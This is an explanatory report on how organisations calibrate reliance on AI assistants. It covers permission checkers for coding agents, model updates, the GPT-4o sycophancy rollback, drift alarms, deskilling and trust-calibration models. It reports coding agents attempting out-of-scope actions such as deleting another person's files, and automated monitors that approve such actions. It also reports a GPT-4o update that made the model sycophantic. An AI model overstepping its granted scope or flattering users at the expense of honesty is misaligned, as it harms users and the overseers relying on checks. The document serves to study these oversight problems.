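An automated check avoids reviewer fatigue, but the user then relies on the checker, and evidence about the agent is little help in judging the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The first group is large, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

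On other tasks, the same kind of check performed much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three products on software maintenance tasks with harmless but vague requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the action. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions that each checker approved, before and after the researchers added the missing limits to the requests.

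| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Approved with the original request | Approved with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not consistently help. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker could not have known about it. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions, with none in 384 attempts.

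These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers took the added limits from the answer key, so real instructions would be less complete. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether people would have done better. Still, Claude Code's check stopped 89% of dangerous commands in one study and 46% of out-of-scope actions in another. A buyer who saw only the first figure could rely far too much on the check to stop out-of-scope actions.

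The contracts firm would face this problem if the developer added a second model to check payment dates. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of dates wrong. If the checker catches 89% of the errors, 0.22% of dates remain wrong, well below the firm's limit of 1%. If it catches only 46%, 1.08% remain wrong, and the firm should not let the dates through unattended. For the firm to be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 10% of errors, the checker would need to catch about 30 known errors without a miss. The assistant would take about 1,500 dates to make 30 errors, so testing the checker on the assistant's past mistakes is faster. The firm should also count how many correct dates the checker rejects, because staff who see mostly false alarms will start approving flagged dates by reflex too.

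Unattended use also needs limits that the software enforces. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. But limits protect people only if they specify in advance which actions are allowed. Yan's participants who wrote standing rules for the simulated assistant chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions it asked about, while those who reviewed every action individually approved 40%.

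The firm could let the software enter a payment date unattended if the contract is typed, has no amendments and involves less than $10,000, and if the supplier receives the date in time to object. For any other contract, the software should make a member of staff open the clause and type in the date before it shows the assistant's answer, instead of just asking them to click "approve".

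## Resetting reliance after updates, drift and failures

The firm's evidence about the assistant comes from one version of the software, one mix of contracts and a team with certain skills. When any of these changes, the firm has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

### How a more accurate version can let more errors through

Suppose the old version of the clause flagger is always right on standard clauses, which make up 60% of clauses, and right half the time on heavily negotiated ones, which make up the other 40%. The reviewers have learned this, so they accept its output on standard clauses and always check the rest and correct any errors. The developer then releases a version that is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and the reviewers carry on as before. The table shows the results for 100 clauses.

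| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 60 standard clauses, which nobody checks | 0 | 6 |
| Errors on 40 negotiated clauses, which reviewers correct | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy before checks | 80% | 90% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 6 |

Telling the reviewers about the change has limited benefit, because the new version's errors could be in any clause. If reviewers have time to check k of the 100 clauses, where k is at most 40, they let through 20 − 0.5k errors with the old version and 10 − 0.1k with the new one, so the new version is better only if they check fewer than 25. Reviewers who check more than that benefit more from knowing where to look than from a lower overall error rate.

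In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with a game. Online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and using a reliable but slow calculation instead earned nothing. After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new errors, but if it did add them, they did worse than workers who got no update.

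The payments made this result likely. Even a worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would have gained only 15 cents from the update over the last 75 objects, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer. But the workers learned the outcome after every object, and their performance stabilised again. Clause reviewers rarely get such feedback, so they could keep making the same mistakes for much longer.

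### Measuring and reducing new errors

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

An update that adds no new errors scores 1. In the clause example, the old version was right on 80 of 100 clauses. If the new version's only new errors are the six on standard clauses, it scores 74/80, or 0.925.

However, the score doesn't show whether anyone will catch the new errors. Another update could still get all 60 standard clauses right while fixing 16 of the old version's errors on negotiated clauses and introducing six new ones there. It would also be 90% accurate and score 92.5%, but the reviewers would catch all its errors. The firm should therefore calculate the score separately for the clauses nobody checks, where the first update scores 90% and the second 100%. Bansal and colleagues similarly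 distinguish updates that are compatible with the old model everywhere from those that are compatible only where a particular user trusts it.

Developers can train for compatibility. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which is larger when the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λD

where D equals L on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, a mistake on something the old version got right counts twice as much as any other mistake. The developer can raise λ to get fewer new errors, usually at some cost in overall accuracy.

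In tests on data sets for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, replacing a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000 gave compatibility scores of only 0.40 to 0.76 without the penalty. The first models were weak and probably got many cases right by luck, so developers of a mature product should expect higher scores. With the penalty, developers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a large loss.

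Language models can also start failing problems they used to solve when developers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, out of 43 to 125. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found more of these failures when the overall improvement was smaller, so a firm shouldn't skip testing because an update is minor. These models are much smaller than the best current ones, so the results don't show how often a current model would fail in this way.

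Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that could identify the lost answers during use. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence identified them well if the researchers already knew that the old model had been right, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on one benchmark. Without that knowledge, which users seldom have, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of three trials, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. The firm would do better to compare the versions before switching.

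### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass its tests and still make a model worse, as happened with an update that OpenAI withdrew from GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

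| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

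OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because such trials measure things like thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would probably do well in both training and the trial.

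The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode was short, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

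OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. These promises were sensible, but because a sycophancy test would mainly catch a repeat of the same fault, the commitment to act on testers' unease is more useful for faults nobody has thought to measure.

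Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's published specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). Reading the specification would not have warned a customer that the model had stopped following it.

### Testing an update and explaining it to users

The firm's purchase agreement should require notice of every update and keep the old version available for a month or so. Before switching, the firm can run both versions on the 2,000 contract dates it has already confirmed. This takes little staff time, but the comparison is reliable only if the developer hasn't used those contracts for training. Suppose the old version made ten errors and the new one makes eight, but seven of the eight are new errors on simple typed contracts, whose dates go into the payment system unchecked. The firm should then keep the old version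 or start checking those contracts again.

For clause flags, the firm may have only a few hundred clauses with agreed answers. It can also run both versions on recent contracts and have a lawyer judge only the clauses where they disagree. If the versions agree on a clause, they are both right or both wrong, so that clause doesn't affect which is more accurate. But a lawyer who reads only the disagreements can't tell how many risky clauses both versions miss.

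Users need to know what an update has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people train a simulated agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. After participants corrected the agent's moves, the software proposed an updated version. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them, some on the board they had just corrected and others on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When the update made the agent worse across a range of boards, people who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

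Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking users which they prefer would not have revealed the better one. The method is limited for real products because the researchers needed to know how to score both agents to find the most revealing board, and because one large difference can mislead users if the update helps in most other cases. The contracts team should see several clauses that the new version gets wrong and several that it fixes, and how common each kind is. Replaying the fault that prompted the update would mostly reassure them that the developer had fixed that one fault.

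### Detecting drift

Performance can also decline without an update, for example because suppliers start using a new contract template. The firm signs only about eight contracts a week, too few for it to detect the decline quickly. But if the developer has 50 similar customers, together they sign about 385 a week. Suppose these customers report the results of 200 checks a week, one per contract, and normally find two errors.

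If errors occur independently, the number found in a week roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events:

P(x errors) = e^(−2) 2^x / x!

The probability of five or fewer errors in a week is 98.3%, so six or more occur by chance in about 1.7% of weeks. If six errors trigger an alarm, the developer can expect roughly one false alarm a year. The table shows how quickly the rule detects a real change.

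| Rate of errors found | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 1.7% | 60 weeks |
| 2% | 21% | 4.7 weeks |
| 3% | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 5% | 93% | 1.1 weeks |

The weekly rule is good at detecting sudden failures but slow to detect a doubling of the error rate. The developer could add a second alarm for 15 or more errors in four weeks. If the error rate has doubled, the second alarm has about a 63% chance of going off in the first four weeks. That is almost the same as the weekly rule, but the second alarm causes a false alarm only about once every four years. The weekly rule is still necessary because four weeks is too long to wait to learn that one date in 20 is wrong.

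Too few reported errors can also be a warning. If nothing has changed, the chance of three weeks in a row without any is only about one in 400. The assistant may have improved, but the checkers may also have stopped paying attention. Before assuming the assistant has improved, the developer should ask its customers to plant some known errors and see whether the checkers catch them.

Many alarms will be false. If the error rate really jumps once every two years, false alarms will outnumber true ones by almost two to one. The first response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse. Customers go back to checking every date while the developer looks for what the errors have in common.

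| What the errors have in common | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| They began with a new version | The update | Restore the old version |
| They come from one template or office | New kinds of input | Keep checking those contracts and relax checks on the rest |
| One customer's new checker found most of them | Better checking | Raise the estimate of the normal error rate, and decide again whether it is acceptable |
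| Nothing obvious | Chance or a general decline | Check another 200 dates at once |

If another 200 checks also find six or more errors, chance is an unlikely explanation. Whatever the cause, customers should go back and check the dates they have entered without checking since the last normal week, starting with the payments due soonest. If the fault was real, the affected contracts need a new run of error-free checks before anyone stops checking them again, but if the alarm was false, the earlier results still count.

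This kind of monitoring is too slow to catch missed clauses. For those, the firm can watch for changes in the assistant's inputs, such as a rising share of scanned leases, and have a lawyer read a few contracts of the new kind in full.

### How people react to failures

Users often react more strongly to a decline in reliability than to an equal improvement, according to studies that Liebherr and colleagues review. False alarms can also reduce trust more than misses do. In one study, people trusted a system even more after it recovered from a small, brief lapse, but not after a serious one.

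The simple trust equation given earlier shows how a short fault can have a long effect. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% for ten working days and then recovers. If trust falls with a time constant of five days, it reaches about 65% by the end of the fault. If it then rises with a time constant of 20 days, it needs about 36 more working days to come within five points of 95%. During those seven weeks, the team would probably redo a lot of the assistant's correct work.

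Some of this caution is reasonable, because a failure can mean that the system has changed. But one error is weak evidence. If the firm had found ten errors in 2,000 dates, an error in the next one would raise its mean estimate of the error rate only from about 0.55% to 0.60%. Six errors in a week should affect the team's reliance much more than one embarrassing error that everybody hears about.

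People may even abandon a system that still does better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the model's. The contracts team was right on 60% of clauses without help and the assistant was right on 80%, so giving up on the assistant after a bad week would usually be a mistake, unless that week showed that its accuracy had fallen below 60%.

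Others say they have lost trust but barely change how they use the system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review, found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall to match. It also found that fewer studies measured behaviour than attitudes after a system's performance had declined. After a failure, the firm should therefore look at how often staff open the clause rather than how annoyed they sound.

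A failure on one task may also affect reliance on another. *The Belief Update Gate* notes that people can carry expectations from one task to the next even when the tasks differ substantially. If the assistant misses an expensive clause, the team might start retyping payment dates, even though the assistant still reads those well. The firm should report failures by task and say which tasks they don't affect.

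### Apologies, explanations and corrections

*Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared ways of repairing trust in a robot that repeatedly made mistakes while working with people. After each mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was. Denials worked worst, and the other three had similar effects.

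Fully restoring trust in a robot that kept making mistakes would have been the wrong result. An apology gives users no information about whether the next output will be right, so if it raises their trust while the fault remains, it makes their calibration worse. The firm owes an apology to a supplier it paid late, but it shouldn't use apologies to get its own staff to rely on the assistant again.

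An explanation of a failure is useful if it helps people predict errors. If a team is told that "the assistant swapped the day and month in contracts from the Dublin office between 3 and 14 March", they can recheck those contracts and keep using the assistant for others. A notice that "the model experienced an issue with date formats" doesn't tell them which contracts to recheck. The explanation also needs to be true, but developers may not know the cause of a language model's error for some time. OpenAI described its account of the GPT-4o update as an early assessment, which was appropriate a few days after the event.

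Correcting the fault is the only one of these measures that makes the system more trustworthy. The developer should restore a working version or fix the current one, then give the team test results on the kind of contract that failed. Letting users correct the output can also help, since Dietvorst and colleagues found in a later paper that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. An edit button on each payment date may therefore make the team less likely to abandon the assistant, but the firm should log the edits to check whether they make the dates less accurate.

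### When users lose skill

Months of relying on a system can also change what people can do without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the introduction with those they did without AI in the three months after.

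| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

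Critics replied that an observational study can't establish this, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the before and after groups, which may have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In randomised trials, such systems have usually raised detection rates, but the third row of the table shows a lower rate with AI than without it a few months earlier. This supports the critics, because it suggests that something besides the doctors' skill changed. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose an ability, although it may be long enough for them to pay less attention.

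The study is a good reason to measure skill, but not to assume that AI reduces it by a fifth. A better test would randomly choose which doctors get AI and then have both groups work without it.

A decline would be costly for the contracts firm because the lawyer is its main protection against missed clauses. In the earlier example, the assistant missed the one risky clause in 10% of contracts, the average loss was $20,000, and a lawyer caught 60% of the misses, so the remaining misses cost an average of $800 per contract. If the catch rate fell to 30%, they would cost $1,400. The lawyer's reading would still be worth its $100 cost, but the firm would be less safe even though the assistant had not changed. The firm would also cope less well if it had to switch the assistant off after a failure.

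Marking clauses before seeing the flags gives the lawyer regular practice and the firm a record of unaided performance. The firm shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small changes in that record. It would need about 390 clauses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 60% to 50%. The skill of finding payment dates needs less protection, since anyone on the team can relearn it. But a few people should still enter some dates by hand each month so that the firm can manage without the assistant.

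### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have had to decide whether every improvement to an AI product needs a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before it makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan contain

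- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The agency reviews the plan along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

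A predetermined change control plan generally can't be used to give a device a new purpose. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes narrow exceptions for the stated indications for use. For example, a plan for a device in the highest-risk class may let the manufacturer name a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

The rules are still developing. Congress explicitly authorised the agency to accept these plans in 2022 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The agency's separate guidance for devices without AI was still a draft as of September 2026. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised principles that other countries can use for software of all kinds. The same month, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to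 regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It received more than 500 comments, with competing views (RAPS, *GenAI*). It's therefore not yet clear how the agency will treat a device whose underlying language model changes several times a year.

Under this approach, the manufacturer sets the test before it knows the result, so it has less room to excuse a disappointing update than if it decided case by case. But the plan's value depends on its tests. A plan that required only higher accuracy would allow the update to the clause flagger, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 90% while undetected errors rose from none to 6%.

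The contracts firm can write a similar plan into its purchase agreement, even though no regulator requires one. The agreement could let the developer replace the underlying model if the new version makes no more errors than the old one on the firm's 2,000 confirmed dates, and no new errors on the simple contracts that nobody checks. The developer would have to give two weeks' notice and list the kinds of contract on which the versions differ. Letting the assistant approve payments or write to suppliers would be a new use, so the firm would start again with a silent test.

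## Evaluating models that track and correct users' trust

So far, the firm has managed its reviewers' reliance by hand. A trust-calibration model would automate some of this. Suppose the developer offers one as an add-on that tracks how each reviewer uses the clause flags, estimates how much the reviewer trusts them, and shows a warning when that trust seems too high or too low. The firm has to decide whether the add-on works, but the research behind it may report an impressive figure for only one of these steps.

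### Three parts that can fail separately

A trust-calibration model estimates how much a user trusts or relies on an AI system, estimates how much trust or reliance is warranted, and tries to correct the difference, for example with a warning or an explanation. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others. Suppose the model measures exactly how much a reviewer trusts an AI assistant, but its developer took the assistant's accuracy from a public benchmark, where it was 95%. On the firm's own contract clauses, the assistant is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who correctly expects 80% will then get a message urging more trust. If the developer corrects the accuracy figure, the message will appear at the right times, but reviewers may still click past it.

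Researchers can test an estimate of users' trust against what users say or do, but testing an estimate of how much trust is warranted requires separate evidence about the system. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, define trust as appropriate when the chance of success that a person expects equals the system's actual chance. Checking this requires measuring the actual chance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges the problem. It had no measure of system performance, so it asked users whether they thought their trust matched that performance, but an overconfident user would say yes.

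How much trust is warranted also depends on how often the user is right without help. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tries to estimate the user's chance of being right on each new case. It fits a decision tree to the user's past decisions, lets the user revise the resulting rules, and bases the estimate on those rules.

To test a correction, researchers need to compare people who receive it with people who don't. Some systems estimate this difference in advance. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one called Pred-RC, which decides when to show the AI's confidence by predicting whether someone will rely on the AI with and without that information.

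### Predicting the trust that people report

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that only estimates trust. It predicts a person's trust in a robot, from 0 to 1, using the robot's record of successes and failures. The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, whose mean is the prediction:

predicted trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a weight ws to α, and each failure adds a weight wf to β. The weights and the starting values, α₀ and β₀, differ from person to person.

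If α₀ = 60, β₀ = 40, ws = 20 and wf = 50, trust starts at 0.60. A success on the first task raises trust to 80/120, or 0.67, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40, which is three times as large a change. After 90 successes and ten failures, trust is about 0.78, and one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. The model therefore reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience.

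Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. In leave-one-out testing, the researchers learned the typical weights from 38 people, predicted the remaining person's ratings, and repeated this for everyone. This is a much better test than fitting all 39 people at once, because a flexible model can fit people it has already seen and still fail on a new one.

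The average root mean square error (RMSE) was 0.072, a typical miss of about seven points on a 100-point scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. Guo and Yang modified these so that all three used the robot's performance but no other information about users' behaviour, which may have put the older models at a disadvantage.

The model also relied on frequent ratings from the new person, who rated their trust after each of the first ten trials and then after every tenth trial. The model adjusted its weights after each rating. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th. An obvious baseline is to repeat the person's last rating, but Guo and Yang don't report its error. Most participants' trust eventually stabilized, so if it typically changed by 0.05 between ratings, this baseline would be more accurate than the model.

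The average also obscures the fact that the model describes some people badly. Most participants updated their trust roughly as it predicts, but others were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three types among 130 people using a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. It predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy from traits such as neuroticism and extraversion. That is useful only if the most common type makes up much less than 70% of people, since otherwise always guessing that type would do as well. A firm would also need a strong justification for collecting personality data about its lawyers.

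### Why an accurate prediction can describe lasting under-trust

The model implies a level at which trust settles. If the robot succeeds with probability r, then n tasks bring about rn successes and (1 − r)n failures, so

predicted trust ≈ (α₀ + rn·ws) / (α₀ + β₀ + rn·ws + (1 − r)n·wf)

As n grows, the starting values stop mattering and n cancels out:

long-run trust = r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

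With r = 0.9, ws = 20 and wf = 50, this is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. The person ends up trusting a robot that succeeds 90% of the time as if it succeeded 78% of the time, and further experience doesn't close the gap. Even if the model predicted all of this person's ratings perfectly, the person would still trust the robot too little. Long-run trust equals reliability only if the two weights are equal or the robot always succeeds or always fails. The weights of 20 and 50 come from an illustration in the paper, but the weights Guo and Yang estimated were also generally larger for failures.

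With the same weights, long-run trust would be 0.99 for a date extractor that is right 99.5% of the time, but 0.62 for a clause flagger that is right 80% of the time. In the earlier test, reviewers were right on 60% of clauses without help. Reviewers who knew this and whose trust in the flagger was 0.62 would see little reason to prefer its judgement to their own, although the flagger is right much more often.

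This reading assumes that a trust rating of 0.78 means expecting success 78% of the time. Participants rated their trust rather than the chance of success, so the two scales may not match. Lower trust may also be reasonable if a failure does more harm than a success does good. RMSE measures only how close the predictions are to the ratings, so a low value can't settle either question.

The model would also be difficult to use for clause flags. It requires immediate feedback on whether each output was right, but a missed clause may not be discovered for years. It also assumes that reliability never changes. Suppose an update cuts reliability from 90% to 50% after the 100 tasks in the example. After another 20 tasks, ten of them failures, the model still predicts trust of 0.66, although the long-run level of trust it predicts is now 0.29. Real users might react much faster. Zahedi and colleagues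 add that models based only on reliability leave out how a system reaches its goal. A lawyer might reasonably lose trust in an assistant that flags the right clause for an absurd reason, and a record of successes and failures wouldn't predict this.

### Measuring miscalibration as lost reward

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, leave people's attitudes aside and look at the results of their decisions. They define a calibration distance:

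calibration distance = reward from the best possible answers − reward actually received

With one point for each right answer, the reviewers who were right on 153 of 200 clauses have a distance of 47.

To reduce this distance, Henrique and Santos propose an indicator that marks each opinion as one to trust or not. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choice is best in a given situation. The algorithm uses the facts of the case, the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the team's provisional decision to estimate the best answer. It marks the opinions that match this estimate as trustworthy, then learns from the outcome.

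Henrique and Santos tested the indicator by replaying decisions from three earlier experiments. They ran three bandit algorithms on each dataset, shuffling the cases 100 times. The table shows the share of the maximum reward in one condition of each of the first two experiments and in all of the third.

| Task | Logged decisions | People with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
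| Would someone want a second date? | 3,390 | 64% | 70% | 96% | 40% |
| Would a released defendant break the terms of release? | 11,000 | 58% | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| What type of bowel lesion does a video show? | 8,619 | 69% | 73% | 91% | 51% |

Henrique and Santos report gains of 10% to 38%, which roughly matches the gain over always following the AI. Compared with the decisions people actually made, the gains in their main results are about 14% to 51%.

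These gains come from the best algorithm for each task, and a different one performed best each time. The worst algorithm did worse than people in all three rows. As with choosing between builds of the assistant, a fairer test would measure the gain on data that wasn't used to choose the algorithm.

Repeated cases may also have made the task easier. The medical data contain 8,619 decisions about 504 videos, so each video appears about 17 times on average. After the shuffling, an algorithm could learn a lesion's diagnosis from one doctor's decision and use it for another doctor, if something like the AI's confidence score made the video recognisable. In one dating condition, the best algorithm scored 1,947 out of 1,958, which is surprisingly high for predicting whether someone will want to see a near-stranger again. Repeated profiles could explain that score. Replays should keep all decisions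 about a case together, in either the training data or the test data. This would matter to the contracts firm because it wants help with new contracts.

The result for defendants may have an even simpler explanation, which is that the winning algorithm, a decision tree, always forecast zero risk. The reward for each forecast was 100 minus its distance from the outcome, which was 0 if the defendant complied and 100 if not. The decision tree earned exactly 744,700 points in all 100 shuffles of the cases, whereas an algorithm that learns as it goes would normally earn slightly different totals in different orders. Always forecasting zero risk would earn 744,700 points in any order if the defendant complied in 7,447 of the 11,000 cases. The identical totals don't prove that the decision tree did this, but they are a reason to include a constant forecast among the baselines.

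The scoring rule favours extreme forecasts over honest ones. If a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms, an honest forecast of 30 scores 58 points on average, while a forecast of zero scores 70. Measured by calibration distance, the honest forecaster would appear worse calibrated than one who forecasts zero.

### Two objections to calibration distance and its test

Henrique and Santos acknowledge that no user saw the indicator's advice and leave user tests to future work, but the reported gains assume that people would always follow it. If always following the advice would raise the reviewers' accuracy from 76.5% to 90%, following it in a random half of the cases where it disagreed with them would raise their accuracy to only about 83%. They might do worse if the indicator's mistakes were especially convincing.

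Showing the advice could also affect the indicator's input, the team's provisional decision, because reviewers who know that another opinion is coming may put less thought into that decision. The firm would then have to measure RAIR and RSR for the indicator as well as for the assistant.

Another objection to the definition of calibration distance is that it includes losses that have nothing to do with trust. In the test of 200 clauses, the reviewers and the assistant were both wrong from the start on 20. Reviewers who always knew whom to trust would still lose those 20 points. The other 27 of the 47 lost points came from trusting the wrong party. More than 40% of the distance in this example therefore comes from clauses that neither party could answer, although Henrique and Santos say that the distance doesn't depend on how well the individual members perform.

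Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance avoids this problem because its ideal decision-maker can choose only between the two answers given, and so could score at most 180, not 200. The indicator isn't limited to the answers given. When a task has many possible answers and the indicator rejects all the opinions, it can offer its own. When a task has only two possible answers and both parties give the same one, rejecting it reveals the other. The indicator is then a third adviser, and some of its gain may come from being better at the task.

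Researchers could test this by removing the human and AI opinions from the indicator's inputs. If the indicator did just as well without them, its success would not come from judging whom to trust. The firm might still welcome a better adviser, but it should then compare the indicator with other contract assistants instead of treating it as a tool for calibrating trust.

### A running system with a trust gap

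The chatbot built by Ding and colleagues, CRiDiT, puts all three parts into one running system. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, with one session each and 144 logged steps in total. At each step, the participant sent a request, read the reply, accepted or rejected it, and gave several ratings. The software then calculated

trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

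Both estimates run from 0 to 1. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. The threshold was 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring.

The human estimate came mostly from whether the participant accepted the reply (a weight of about 85%) and partly from the ratings. The machine estimate came from an observer, who could add instructions to a request before it went to the language model, to damage or improve the reply. The observer then labelled this event as positive or negative and entered its severity. The machine estimate therefore records the observer's view of the event, and nobody measured the quality of the reply. Participants didn't know the observer was intervening.

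Ding and colleagues identify three ways in which the system departed from its own requirements:

| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Begin from a reasonable estimate of trustworthiness | The machine score began at 0.925, the model's result on a general benchmark, while the human estimate averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "under-trust" before anyone had sent a request |
| React more readily when the stakes are higher | Law had the strictest threshold but crossed it least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 82% in finance |
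| Match the action to the problem | The plan prescribed explanations for over-trust, but explanations that added context narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while corrections narrowed it in all six |

The thresholds were probably too small for any current estimate of trust. The system would have called for action on 103 of the 144 steps. Even if its machine score were perfect and its estimate of the user's trust were as accurate as Guo and Yang's, with normally distributed errors of about 0.072, a threshold of 0.07 would flag a perfectly calibrated user about a third of the time.

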